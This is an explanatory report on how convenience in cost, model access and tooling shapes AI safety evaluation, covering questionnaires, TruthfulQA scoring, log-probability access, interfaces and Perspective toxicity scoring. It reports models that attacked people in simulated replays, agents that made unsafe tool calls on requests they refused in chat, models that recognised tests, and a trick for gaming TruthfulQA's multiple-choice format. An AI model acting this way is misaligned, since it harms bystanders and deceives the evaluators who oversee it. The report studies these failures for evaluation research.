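# How infrastructure convenience determines which AI safety properties get measured

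## How a safety test produces a number, and where convenience enters

AI safety evaluation is the testing of AI systems to estimate how likely they are to cause harm, or to help a person cause it. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and university groups run their own. The results are usually numbers, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refused. Evaluators choose what to test and how based partly on the importance of a risk, but also on their budgets, their access to the model and the software at hand. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often these practical matters determine what is measured, because the published number does not show why evaluators chose the test.

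An easy way to test whether an AI system would harm a bystander to finish a task is to describe the situation to the model and ask. It takes more work to put the model in the situation as an agent (a language model that software connects to tools, so that it can run commands and work through many steps) and watch what it does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did both in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and were following up an incident in which a model under test had tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In simulated replays, six of the seven models they compared often went ahead with the attack in circumstances where the same model, when asked directly, said the attack would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of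 the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the target was a real person.

A similar split appears in much simpler tests. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each harmful request twice, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The tool version named particular tools, so wording may account for some of the difference. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the split within a single response. Across seven models, the rate of declining in words after already issuing the tool call was 33.6%.

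Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that safety assessment relies far too heavily on questionnaires. A typical questionnaire describes an imaginary scenario to the model in a few lines, often with ready-made answers to pick from, and the reply is treated as a sign of how the model would behave. This works only if a bare model's answers carry over to the same model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds an agent information and turns its output into actions. They call this assumption scaffold-generalization and give four reasons to doubt it. An agent reads a long, untidy stream of messages and files, whereas a questionnaire makes the moral issue obvious. An agent builds its own course of action out of small steps. It gets feedback from its surroundings and adapts, and the scaffold gives it memory and prompts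 it to plan. They also cite evidence that models change their answers after trivial changes to a question, and that agents often carry out requests the same models refuse in chat. They concede that all this is preliminary, and they still see a use for questionnaires in judging the risks of chat itself.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest that questionnaires persist because they are convenient: they are easier to set up, need much less computation and produce answers that are easy to grade. This explanation is plausible when the alternative is a long agent task. It is less convincing for the simplest tool tests, which use mock tools and cost little more than a chat test. *Mind the GAP* (2026), an earlier study by Cartagena and Teixeira of the same gap between words and tool calls, had no outside funding.

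### The stages of a test

A safety property is a characteristic of an AI system that bears on harm, such as how often it helps with a dangerous request or hides that it took a shortcut. A metric is the number that evaluators report for a property, by a stated procedure. A proxy is a metric that they use in place of the property of interest because it is easier to obtain. A choice is convenience-driven when cost, access or available tools determine it, rather than the importance of the property. Such choices can occur at any of eight stages of a safety test.

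A safety test starts with the choice of a property to measure. Defining "safety" or "harm" precisely takes work, and it is easier to use a familiar label and leave the definition loose. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test items), 39 of them on safety, and found their documentation so uneven that the researchers had to assign the concepts themselves. One benchmark was described as measuring "safety discrimination capabilities" and another as a "content safety dataset"; the researchers classified both as "safety detection". *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of safety benchmarks, found that only 38% tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. It also describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which designers first turn an abstract idea into a set of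 prompts and then reduce the model's behaviour on those prompts to a score.

Next, someone writes the test items. The cheapest format is a single prompt and reply, which 68% of the benchmarks in that survey use. This format misses whatever develops over a conversation, such as a user gradually wearing down a model's refusal. Using material already at hand also lowers the cost. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmark articles and found that 27% relied at least partly on such convenience sampling, though these were mostly capability tests, so the figure is only a hint about safety tests. Short items can also make the expected answer obvious. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter discusses a test question in which a traveller to Thailand asks whether to choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. People seldom compare the two except to make a point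 about cruelty, and one model began its visible reasoning by noting that the user probably wanted help with an ethical choice. The newsletter recommends long, realistic tasks that contain the dilemma without drawing attention to it, but acknowledges that they cost considerably more.

Evaluators then need access to the model. Ordinary customer access is the easiest to get, but it may return only text, without log-probabilities (the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a piece of text) or the model's full reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full reasoning of every model they analysed, so they could report that the models explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which the models attacked, depending on the model. An evaluator who saw only actions and final answers could not have measured this.

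The evaluation harness is the software that feeds test items to a model, collects the outputs and computes scores. For an agent, it also manages rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, usually with many steps. Short rollouts and a small token budget (the limit on how much text a model may process or produce) save money, but the test misses anything the agent would have done later. In an evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that one model often reached the limit on how much text it could handle, and they note that its rate of harmful actions might have been higher in longer runs. A simple harness also limits what a test can measure. Gupta and colleagues used one with no memory or planning module, so their results describe single decisions rather than long projects.

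A scorer turns an output into a score. It can be a fixed rule, a classifier, a model or a person, listed roughly from least to most expensive, though some classifiers are free, such as the toxicity rater Perspective. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 rules in Python, each of which checks a tool call for a specific violation, such as a missing approval or a request for protected data. Such rules cost little to run and give the same verdict every time, but they count a harmful act as safe if no rule covers it. To judge refusals in text, the team used one of Anthropic's models and checked it against another Anthropic model on 538 examples. The two agreed in 97.4% of cases, which suggests the verdicts are consistent but doesn't show whether people would agree with either model. The attack success rate, a very common metric, also depends on the scorer. It is the share of adversarial attempts, or of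 targets, for which a scorer judges that the model misbehaved, so changing the scorer can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

After scoring, the evaluator has transcripts, which record the rollouts or conversations, including tool use and any visible reasoning. It is easier to keep only the scores, or to keep everything and read very little of it. Anthropic had the second problem when it looked for cases in which its models had reached real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

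The next step is averaging, and a single mean is the easiest result to report. HELM Safety, a widely used suite, reduces five benchmarks to one figure, which people commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). Readers cannot tell from a mean which component was weak, and the mean is hard to interpret when the components disagree. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that safety benchmarks disagree substantially.

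The choice of denominator matters as much. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, a model called Command R made unsafe tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the five. But it called a tool on only 11% of them in the first place, and every one of those calls was unsafe. To keep the refusal rate from distorting the comparison between chat and tools, they computed what they call conditioned divergence:

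conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests (75%) in chat. Once it had tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289 (52%). A report of the chat refusal rate alone would have left out these unsafe calls.

The last step is publication, often in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A headline score takes little effort to publish, while failed runs, exclusions and unclear results need explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of their comparison of statements and behaviour because it so often suspected that its surroundings were simulated that they did not trust the result. They published this reason, so readers can judge the omission. If an evaluator gives no reason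 for a gap, readers cannot tell whether the test was skipped, run badly or left out because the result was unwelcome.

### Four outcomes for a property

A property, such as an agent's tendency to harm bystanders during a task, falls into one of four categories. It is *measured directly* if evaluators let the agent work and count its harmful acts. Directness is a matter of degree, since a simulated bystander only stands in for a real one, but the behaviour in question does occur. The property is *measured by proxy* if evaluators ask the model what it would do, or count its refusals in chat. It is *measured but not published* if they have the figure but don't release it, and *not measured* if nobody tried to measure it.

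Outsiders can easily confuse the last two groups. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes several hazards that may belong in the final group because they arise around a model rather than in any single output: users who come to rely on a system more than they should, safety that erodes over many sessions, and human reviewers who have formal authority but neither the time nor the evidence to use it. The paper is a perspective piece without new data. It argues that these hazards deserve more attention but does not count how many evaluators ignore them.

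### The streetlight effect

In a 1964 book on method in the behavioural sciences, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan described "the principle of the drunkard's search". A drunkard looks for his house key under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped the key some distance away. Kaplan thought behavioural scientists wasted much effort this way. Searching where it is easiest to look is now called the streetlight effect, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum has applied the idea to questionnaires in a talk, *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*.

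In the joke, we know that the key is somewhere else, and the drunkard admits that he is searching where he is because of the light. In safety testing, both facts are usually harder to establish. A convenient test is reasonable when it covers the place where the harm would occur. For a chatbot without tools, for example, it makes sense to count refusals in chat. Evaluators also seldom say why they chose a test, so the claim that they chose it for convenience needs its own evidence.

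### What counts as evidence of convenience

That evidence comes in three grades. The strongest is a *documented reason*, where the people who chose the metric say they did so because of cost, access or tooling. For example, a hypothetical university group tests whether chatbots give false medical advice, grades only the first reply, and writes in its paper that it could not afford to grade whole conversations. In a real case, Anthropic wrote that it relied on AI agents to search the transcripts in its first scan because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose quickly, though this explains how the transcripts were read, not how a metric was chosen. Even a documented reason is testimony, and it may not be the true reason, since people are more comfortable admitting a shortage of money than fear of the result.

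The middle grade, *change followed by change*, applies when a tool, price or interface changed and the metrics in use changed after it. Suppose a provider stops returning log-probabilities in March, and by September the groups that test its models have replaced a metric of the models' confidence in false answers with a count of hedging words. The order of events is consistent with convenience causing the switch, but the groups may have lost faith in the old metric for other reasons. The case for convenience is much stronger if groups that test other providers' models kept using the old metric.

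A *consistent pattern* is the weakest grade. Evaluators measure the easy property and not the hard one, but something other than convenience could explain their choice. Suppose 38 of 40 test suites are in English only, with no reason given. The cost of translation could explain that, but so could the authors' nationality or intended market. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's explanation for the popularity of questionnaires belongs in this grade because they infer the motive and do not cite test designers who state it.

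Every case needs checking for five causes other than convenience. It helps to ask whether evaluators would run the better test and publish the result if the test were free. If reputation is the real cause, they would not publish it. A developer that fears embarrassment may well pay for a test and then withhold the result, so reputation tends to produce unpublished measurements, while convenience tends to produce proxies and gaps. A legal restriction can look like an attempt to save money, for instance when a privacy rule forbids a company to store the conversations that a researcher would want to read. Commercial incentive is harder to separate from convenience, since a firm that wants to sell a model has reason to prefer a test that is both cheap and flattering. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that lists misaligned incentives among nine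 systemic problems in AI benchmarking.

Of the reasons besides convenience for gaps in safety evidence, scientific difficulty is the one that money does least to remove. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of alignment, that is, of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The researchers could not say how much of the improvement was real, and a larger budget alone would not have settled the question. The fifth reason is secrecy about dangerous information. *Mind the GAP* reports aggregate failure rates but deliberately leaves out recipes for exploiting particular models. Its stated reason is to limit misuse, which has nothing to do with cost.

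## What the model's interface lets an evaluator measure

Most outside evaluators never have a copy of the model they test. They send it text over the internet and receive only what the developer's software returns. Programs usually connect through an API (application programming interface), while the public uses a website or an app. Every interface returns the model's reply, but many leave out log-probabilities or the full reasoning. An evaluator can compute everything on their own machine only if the model is open-weight.

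If the interface returns only text, an evaluator can't compute a metric that needs log-probabilities, however large the budget. They have to drop the metric or find a substitute. The best-documented cases concern whether a model tells the truth and whether its confidence matches how often it is right.

### Scoring an answer by its probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator can use these probabilities to run a multiple-choice test without having the model write anything.

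The evaluator gives the model the question followed by one of the candidate answers. They read off the probability that the model assigned to the answer's first token, then to its second token given the first, and so on to the end. The product of these numbers is the probability of the whole answer. Products of many small numbers become inconveniently tiny, so the software adds logarithms instead:

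log P(answer | question) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

The evaluator does this for each candidate and takes the one with the highest total as the model's choice. The method takes little compute, and nobody has to interpret a freely written reply.

One drawback of using an answer's total log-probability is that it depends on length. Each extra token has a probability below one, so its logarithm is negative and lowers the total. Suppose one answer has four tokens, each with probability 0.5, for a total of 4 × ln 0.5 = −2.77. Another has eight tokens, each with probability 0.6, for a total of 8 × ln 0.6 = −4.09. The shorter answer scores higher, even though each token of the longer one is more probable. If the evaluator divides each total by the number of tokens, the averages are −0.69 and −0.51, so the longer answer scores higher even though the model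 hasn't changed.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, also expect this kind of scoring to penalise longer answers. They add that it can miss an unlisted reply that the model would have been more likely to give.

### TruthfulQA

The history of *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) shows how much can depend on the interface. The benchmark has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It was designed to measure how often a model repeats the misconception, so in the main task the model writes a full-sentence answer and a person judges whether it is true. "No comment" counts as true because it asserts nothing false, so the judge also marks whether the answer is informative. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21%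 of its answers were both true and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87%.

Lin and colleagues did all this judging themselves. They also offered two automated methods as "a quick and reproducible way to assess models".

One was a multiple-choice version of the same questions. The evaluator computes the probability of each reference answer separately, and the model's score on a question is the share of the total that belongs to the true answers:

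score = (summed probability of the true answers) ÷ (summed probability of all reference answers)

With the two answers in the example above as the only options, the model would score 0.79 if the short one were true and 0.21 if the long one were. An online audit of TruthfulQA, *judging by the cover*, reports that the benchmark's true answers tend to be slightly longer than its false ones, so the length effect may count a little against truthful models.

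The move to multiple choice also changed what the test measures, from stating truths to identifying them. A model that writes its own answer has to produce a true statement or decline. In the multiple-choice test, it only has to assign higher probability to the listed truths than to the listed falsehoods, and a false belief that isn't listed doesn't lower its score.

Lin and colleagues also used the multiple-choice format to check their main result. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in both formats, which suggested that the trend wasn't an artefact of human judging. They praised multiple choice for its speed but also valued its reproducibility, so their account doesn't quite establish convenience as the reason they introduced it.

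The other automated method was GPT-judge, a GPT-3 model they trained further on about 22,000 answers labelled true or false. They say they built it because "human evaluation is costly". It was also a much smaller compromise, since the model under test still wrote its own answers and only the scorer changed. GPT-judge agreed with human verdicts 90–96% of the time on models whose answers it had not trained on. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes it as standard practice for TruthfulQA and reports a blind human check in which it slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

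GPT-judge was built on a model that OpenAI controlled, so evaluators lost the judge when OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models. *TruthFlow* (2025) gives this loss of access as the reason for switching to GPT-4 with written instructions.

Changing the judge can change the result substantially. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) had three models judge the same stored answers to all 817 TruthfulQA questions. A Llama model rated 61.1% of the answers both truthful and informative, a Qwen model 50.6% and GPT-6 Astra 39.4%. Sun also tested a method in which the answering model criticises and then revises its own answer. This raised the score by 3.1 percentage points under the Llama judge and lowered it by 3.9 under Astra. The judges disagreed mainly about revisions that were longer than the original answers, because the model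 had twice the token budget when revising. Differences between TruthfulQA scores from 2022 and 2026 may therefore largely reflect the use of different judges.

The shutdown also limited research on whether models had seen the benchmark in training. Haimes and colleagues studied this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing scores on the old and new sets. Lin and colleagues had produced 437 of the original questions by discarding any that a particular GPT-3 model consistently got right. Haimes and colleagues could not apply the same filter without that model, which was one reason they did not test these 437 questions, more than half of the benchmark. In the unfiltered category, some models scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones.

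### How a missing number opened a loophole

TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scoring needs the log-probability of an answer that the evaluator supplies, but Haimes and colleagues found that OpenAI and similar providers no longer returned it. To compare open and closed models using the same method, they showed each model all the options and asked it to pick one. They explicitly give the lack of access as a reason, though they also had doubts about log-probability scoring because of the length effect.

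Evaluators now commonly run TruthfulQA by showing the model all the answer options at once, which gives it information it did not have before. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

The decision tree uses two tricks. The first is to eliminate any answer that implies another answer on the list. One TruthfulQA question is whether water can be turned into wine, and the options include "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" and "Yes, water can be turned into wine". Only one option can be correct, and if the statement about Jesus were correct, the general statement would be too, so the statement about Jesus can be eliminated. The second trick is to choose the odd one out, because several of the false answers are often paraphrases of each other. When TurnTrout had a language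 model apply these tricks, it scored 66.6%, well short of the theoretical figure but about three times the score from random guessing.

A model cannot use either trick under the original scoring, where it sees one answer at a time. The answer lists always had this weakness, but models could exploit it only once evaluators began showing the whole list. Evaluators who switched formats because they lacked log-probabilities therefore introduced a new source of error.

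The TruthfulQA team responded in January 2025 with a version that offers one true and one false answer, matched in length and form where possible. They compared models on the old and new versions and found very similar scores. Nearly all the models did better with two options than with the longer list. If they had been using the extra options as clues, they should have done worse without them, so this loophole probably did not inflate earlier scores by much. The change was still worth making because a later model might exploit the loophole.

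Wording can also give answers away even when the model doesn't see a long list. *judging by the cover* found that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A model that tends to start with "No" would benefit from that difference under either kind of scoring.

### The withdrawal of log-probabilities

The access that Haimes and colleagues lacked in 2024 has since become scarcer. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what the main commercial interfaces returned up to March 2026.

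| Model | Release | Log-probabilities returned? | Maximum tokens listed per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Depends on settings | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Depends on settings | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
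| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
| All Claude models | – | No | – |

Access to log-probabilities declined unevenly at OpenAI, where o1 returned none, GPT-4.1 returned them for 20 tokens, and GPT-5 again returned none. Hsiao places their withdrawal from Gemini at 3.0 Pro in the table but at 3.1 Pro in the main text. Anthropic has never offered log-probabilities for Claude.

The last column matters because these interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position in the model's own reply. Twenty tokens are usually enough when the model answers with a single letter from A to E, but five may leave out some of the letters. Neither number is enough to score a whole sentence that the evaluator supplies, as TruthfulQA requires, because even one token too unlikely to be listed would leave the score incomplete.

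Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran into most of these limits. They tested 11 models and had preregistered their study, meaning that they published their plan before collecting the data. The plan included a comparison between the probabilities of the models' answer tokens and the confidence that the models stated in words. They had to leave out DeepSeek's model, which did not provide usable log-probabilities, and OpenAI's o3, for which they could not get any. For GPT-4o they worked with the top five tokens, so some answer options were missing, and they entered a probability of zero for those. (Hsiao gives the limit for GPT-4o as 20, so the lower figure may not have applied to every user.)

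This documented reason is unusually convincing because Michael and colleagues had committed to running the better test, then ran it on GPT-4o and two Llama models. For most gaps in safety evidence, one has to guess whether evaluators would have run the better test if they could. But access probably doesn't explain every omission. Their comparison includes no Gemini models, although Hsiao lists log-probabilities as available for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

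They also describe a scientific problem that better access would not solve. Many models now reason in writing before they answer. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it will assign a very high probability to C as its final answer, however doubtful the reasoning was. The probability of that last token mostly reflects whether the model can copy its own conclusion. So log-probabilities would have become less useful as a measure of confidence even if every company had kept supplying them.

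Computing time also played a part. Michael and colleagues had complete access to the two Llama models because they ran them themselves, for a combined 283 hours on one high-end processor. They found that recording the token probabilities slowed the work considerably, and they advise anyone repeating the study not to do it. A replication that follows this advice will lack the comparison, regardless of what any company chose to disclose.

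Across the field, evaluators adopted metrics that don't need log-probabilities after interfaces stopped returning them or returned fewer. The individual studies that explain their choice of metric make convenience a likely cause, but reasoning models became common over the same period and also encouraged the change. Companies may have restricted log-probabilities for commercial reasons, since competitors can use them to help copy a model, but the motive would make little difference to evaluators, who have to work with whatever the interface returns.

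### Asking the model how sure it is

Evaluators want a measure of confidence because a false answer does more damage when the model presents it as certain. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual metric is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

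expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 45 of the 60 are right, accuracy in that group is 0.75, which is 0.15 below the model's confidence. If 24 of the 40 are right, accuracy is 0.6 and there is no gap. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

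Calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so it doesn't show which one a model has. Suppose 30 of the 40 less confident answers had been right. The model would then be overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and the calibration error would rise to 0.15. Yet its average confidence would be 0.78 and its overall accuracy 0.75, so on average it would be overconfident by only 0.03. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, as a separate number.

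The formula works with confidence from any source. If log-probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can prompt the model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer, which requires only text output. Michael and colleagues did this with all 11 models and found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%.

The gap varied greatly with difficulty. In one test, a model is given a person's sex and current age, estimates the age at which the person will die, and then states the probability that its estimate is within a certain number of years of the truth. Life tables supply the real probability. When the estimate had to be within one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average and the real probability was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the real probability was 92.0%. An evaluator who tests only easy questions could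 therefore conclude that a model is underconfident.

Stated confidence is also coarse. On the same test, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five percent, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models and fewer than 1% of token probabilities. Still, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in most of the cases where Michael and colleagues could compare them.

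Hsiao provides evidence that stated confidence has become a better substitute for log-probabilities. The study concerns models that judge other models' text, for example by deciding whether a summary is faithful to its source. Earlier research had advised evaluators to use log-probabilities for this because models' stated confidence was too high and clustered on round numbers. Hsiao asked each judge for a true-or-false verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao also told each judge that it had been consistently overconfident in the past, and had it argue for both verdicts before choosing.

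On nine tasks about factual faithfulness, with 300 examples each, the additions reduced calibration error for all ten models tested. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 12.7% to 9.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on average for older models and rose by 0.7 points for newer ones. In a separate test on summaries, Hsiao compared stated confidence with a scoring method based on log-probabilities. On the more subjective judgements, stated confidence performed better than the log-probability method for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but worse for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

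This is good evidence for one use of stated confidence, but it comes from a single family of models. Hsiao writes that the comparison covers only GPT "by necessity, not by choice", because the latest Gemini and Claude models don't return log-probabilities. Evaluators of those models therefore have to use stated confidence as a substitute, without the easiest way to check it.

How much an evaluator needs log-probabilities depends on the property being measured. For testing whether users can rely on a model when it says it is 90% sure, stated confidence is the direct measure, and log-probabilities, which users never see, would be a proxy. But a safety evaluator may want to know whether a model expresses more certainty than its token probabilities support, which requires both measurements. For most leading commercial models, outsiders can now get only the stated confidence.

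### The developer interface and the product

A chat product adds its own hidden instructions, moderation and often web search to the model. An evaluator who tests the model through the developer interface therefore gets results that are a proxy for the behaviour of the product the public uses.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (August 2026), Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues tested how well results from OpenAI's developer interface represent those from the ChatGPT website. They used GPT-5.3 Instant in both, with web search on and off. They drew 198 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. They asked each question three times in each of the four conditions, all within one week, and collected 4,812 responses. The table shows accuracy and the share of questions on which the three runs did not all give the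 same answer.

| Test and condition | Accuracy, developer interface | Accuracy, website | Inconsistent, developer interface | Inconsistent, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| BBQ, search | 77.8% | 75.9% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| SafetyBench, search | 80.6% | 84.4% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

Switching between the developer interface and the website changed accuracy by two to four points. The difference was statistically significant only on SafetyBench, where the website scored lower than the developer interface when search was off and higher when it was on. An evaluator therefore can't correct results from the developer interface by a fixed amount. Search had a larger effect, lowering accuracy in all four comparisons, by almost eight points in one of them. The developer interface without search is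 probably the most convenient to test, and its scores were 6.0 points higher than those of the website with search on BBQ and 4.1 points higher on SafetyBench.

Some of this variation would occur anyway, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Encarnación and colleagues accounted for this by comparing disagreement between the interfaces with disagreement between repeated runs on the same interface. On SafetyBench without search, two runs differed 4.3% of the time on the developer interface and 8.2% on the website, while one run from each interface differed 10.3% of the time. The interface therefore has an effect, but a modest one compared with ordinary randomness.

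The differences were much larger in the parts of a response that multiple-choice scoring does not measure. With search on, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared on both interfaces. On SafetyBench without search, 39.1% of responses from the developer interface contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% on the website. An evaluator would learn little from the developer interface about the advice and sources that people receive.

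The study is less informative about refusals. The model refused only six times, on four questions, and on three of those it refused in one of three runs. This suggests inconsistency, but six refusals are too few to show whether the website is stricter. These benchmarks contain few questions that a model would refuse, and Encarnación and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may not reveal differences in moderation. They also used the website without logging in and tested only one company's model.

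Their account of the work explains why few evaluators use the website. They had to automate a browser, route the traffic through changing addresses and insert delays between questions. The website also didn't give them the model's token probabilities, so they scored the text of each reply and checked by hand any that their software could not match to an option. They argue that evaluators neglect chat products because these are harder to study, and treat the developer interface as good enough. They know the difficulty from experience, but they are inferring other people's motives. The general preference for developer interfaces fits their explanation, but it also has a scientific basis, since a developer interface lets the evaluator control the instructions and settings, which makes a test easier to repeat.

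Even when the interface affects results, the effect may be too small to explain a bad one. Suppose a nonprofit uses the developer interface to ask a chatbot how to vote and finds that a third of the answers are wrong. The developer objects that the test bypassed safeguards on the public website. If the interface changes accuracy by only a few points, as it did in the ChatGPT study, that difference can't account for such a high error rate.

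But the effect could be larger for another company's chatbot or for other questions, so the nonprofit would do better to check than to rely on that study. With fairly little effort, it can repeat a sample of the questions on the public product to find out whether the choice of interface mattered.

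## Free scoring tools: toxicity and the Perspective API

Even with full access to a model, an evaluator still has to score its replies, and reading thousands of them takes time and money. For almost ten years, researchers could send a language model's replies to Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, to estimate how often the model wrote abusive text. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026. Many studies relied on Perspective, and both its makers and its critics documented it closely, so readers can trace how it affected what researchers measured.

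### What Perspective measured

Jigsaw built Perspective to help websites moderate comments. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that the project grew out of a meeting with women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) notes that the original design kept a human moderator involved and others later applied the tool to language models.

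Perspective took a short piece of text and returned a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity, with separate numbers for severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. The scores did not depend on who was speaking, to whom, or what anyone had said before. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the tool scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its documentation. That is roughly 80 words of English, so abuse later in a chatbot's reply would not have affected the score.

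A high score means that toxicity is likely, not that it is severe. In Jigsaw's explanation, which a user quotes on GitHub, a comment with a score of 0.8 is one that 8 out of 10 people would perceive as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Toxic text is much rarer in most places, and this changes what a score implies. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in the balanced dataset, but only 5% of a model's replies are toxic. If the replies otherwise resemble the dataset, Bayes' rule gives:

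odds of toxicity = (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.12

This is a probability of about 11%. Even a score of 0.9 would mean only a 32% chance that the reply was toxic.

Researchers picked a threshold and counted any text that scored above it as toxic. If four replies score 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.95, the toxicity rate is 100% at a threshold of 0.5, 50% at 0.7 and 25% at 0.9. According to a copy of its guidance on ModsysML's website, Jigsaw suggested 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for researchers who filter training data, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose a threshold, such as 0.7, separately for each study and did not report it.

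### How researchers used it

Hartmann and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers that used or studied Perspective. They found 768 records, removed duplicates and irrelevant results, and obtained the full text of 397 papers. Of these, 229 qualified, and the team found another 12 by following citations from datasets. The first author sorted all the papers by hand, and the team used a language model to check the labels. The model's output matched the first author's decision on whether to include a paper in 97.2% of cases, but matched the label for how the paper used Perspective in only 80.3%. After reviewing the disagreements, the team changed three labels.

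| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to test or compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| To score the output of language models, or prompts in adversarial tests | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| To filter text for training language models | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |
| Total | 241 |

In 140 of these papers, Perspective was the measuring instrument, so its errors could pass directly into the findings. The 61 papers on language models matter most for AI safety. Toxicity is only a narrow part of what makes a model harmful, since a model can give instructions for poisoning someone in polite language. Yet Hartmann and colleagues found papers that used a toxicity score to assess the safety of language models without acknowledging that the two differ.

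The best-known test of this kind is *RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They scored sentences from the web with Perspective and selected 25,000 from each quarter of its 0-to-1 scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, which Perspective then scored. One of their two metrics, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or higher. GPT-3's toxicity probability was 50% on non-toxic prompts.

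This metric is very sensitive to rare events, including errors by the scorer. If each continuation has the same independent chance p of a toxic score, then:

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)^25

A value of 50% therefore requires a p of only 2.7%. If a model never wrote anything toxic but the scorer wrongly flagged 1% of its continuations, the reported toxicity probability would be 22%.

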